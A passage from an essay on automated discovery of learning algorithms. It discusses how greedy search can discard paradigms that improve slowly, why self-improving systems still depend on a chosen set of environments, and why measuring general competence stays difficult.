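It can also favour methods that score well now over methods that would lead to better ones later. For many years, neural networks did worse at computer vision than hand-designed methods. An automated search in the 1990s that kept only the highest-scoring methods might well have dropped neural networks. Archives reduce this risk, but Disco57, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all test a new candidate soon after creating it. A new paradigm may need years of development before it beats the old one.

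Systems that improve their own learning methods also still need a useful bias. A learning rule discovered on Atari games will suit environments that resemble them, and Disco103 improved on Disco57 partly because people chose a wider range of environments for it. A third loop could choose the environments, but that loop, and any loop added above it, would need its own objective.

This regress is less damaging than it looks, because recognising success is often easier than designing something that achieves it. Someone who knows nothing about aerodynamics can see whether a machine stays in the air. If the indirect argument works, people only have to supply a measure that rises when a system has the missing part, rather than invent that part themselves. The measure is obvious for flight, but people keep having to replace their measures of general competence. Astra nearly mastered ARC Prize's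 games within months of their release, but that didn't show whether it could keep an unfamiliar job for a year.
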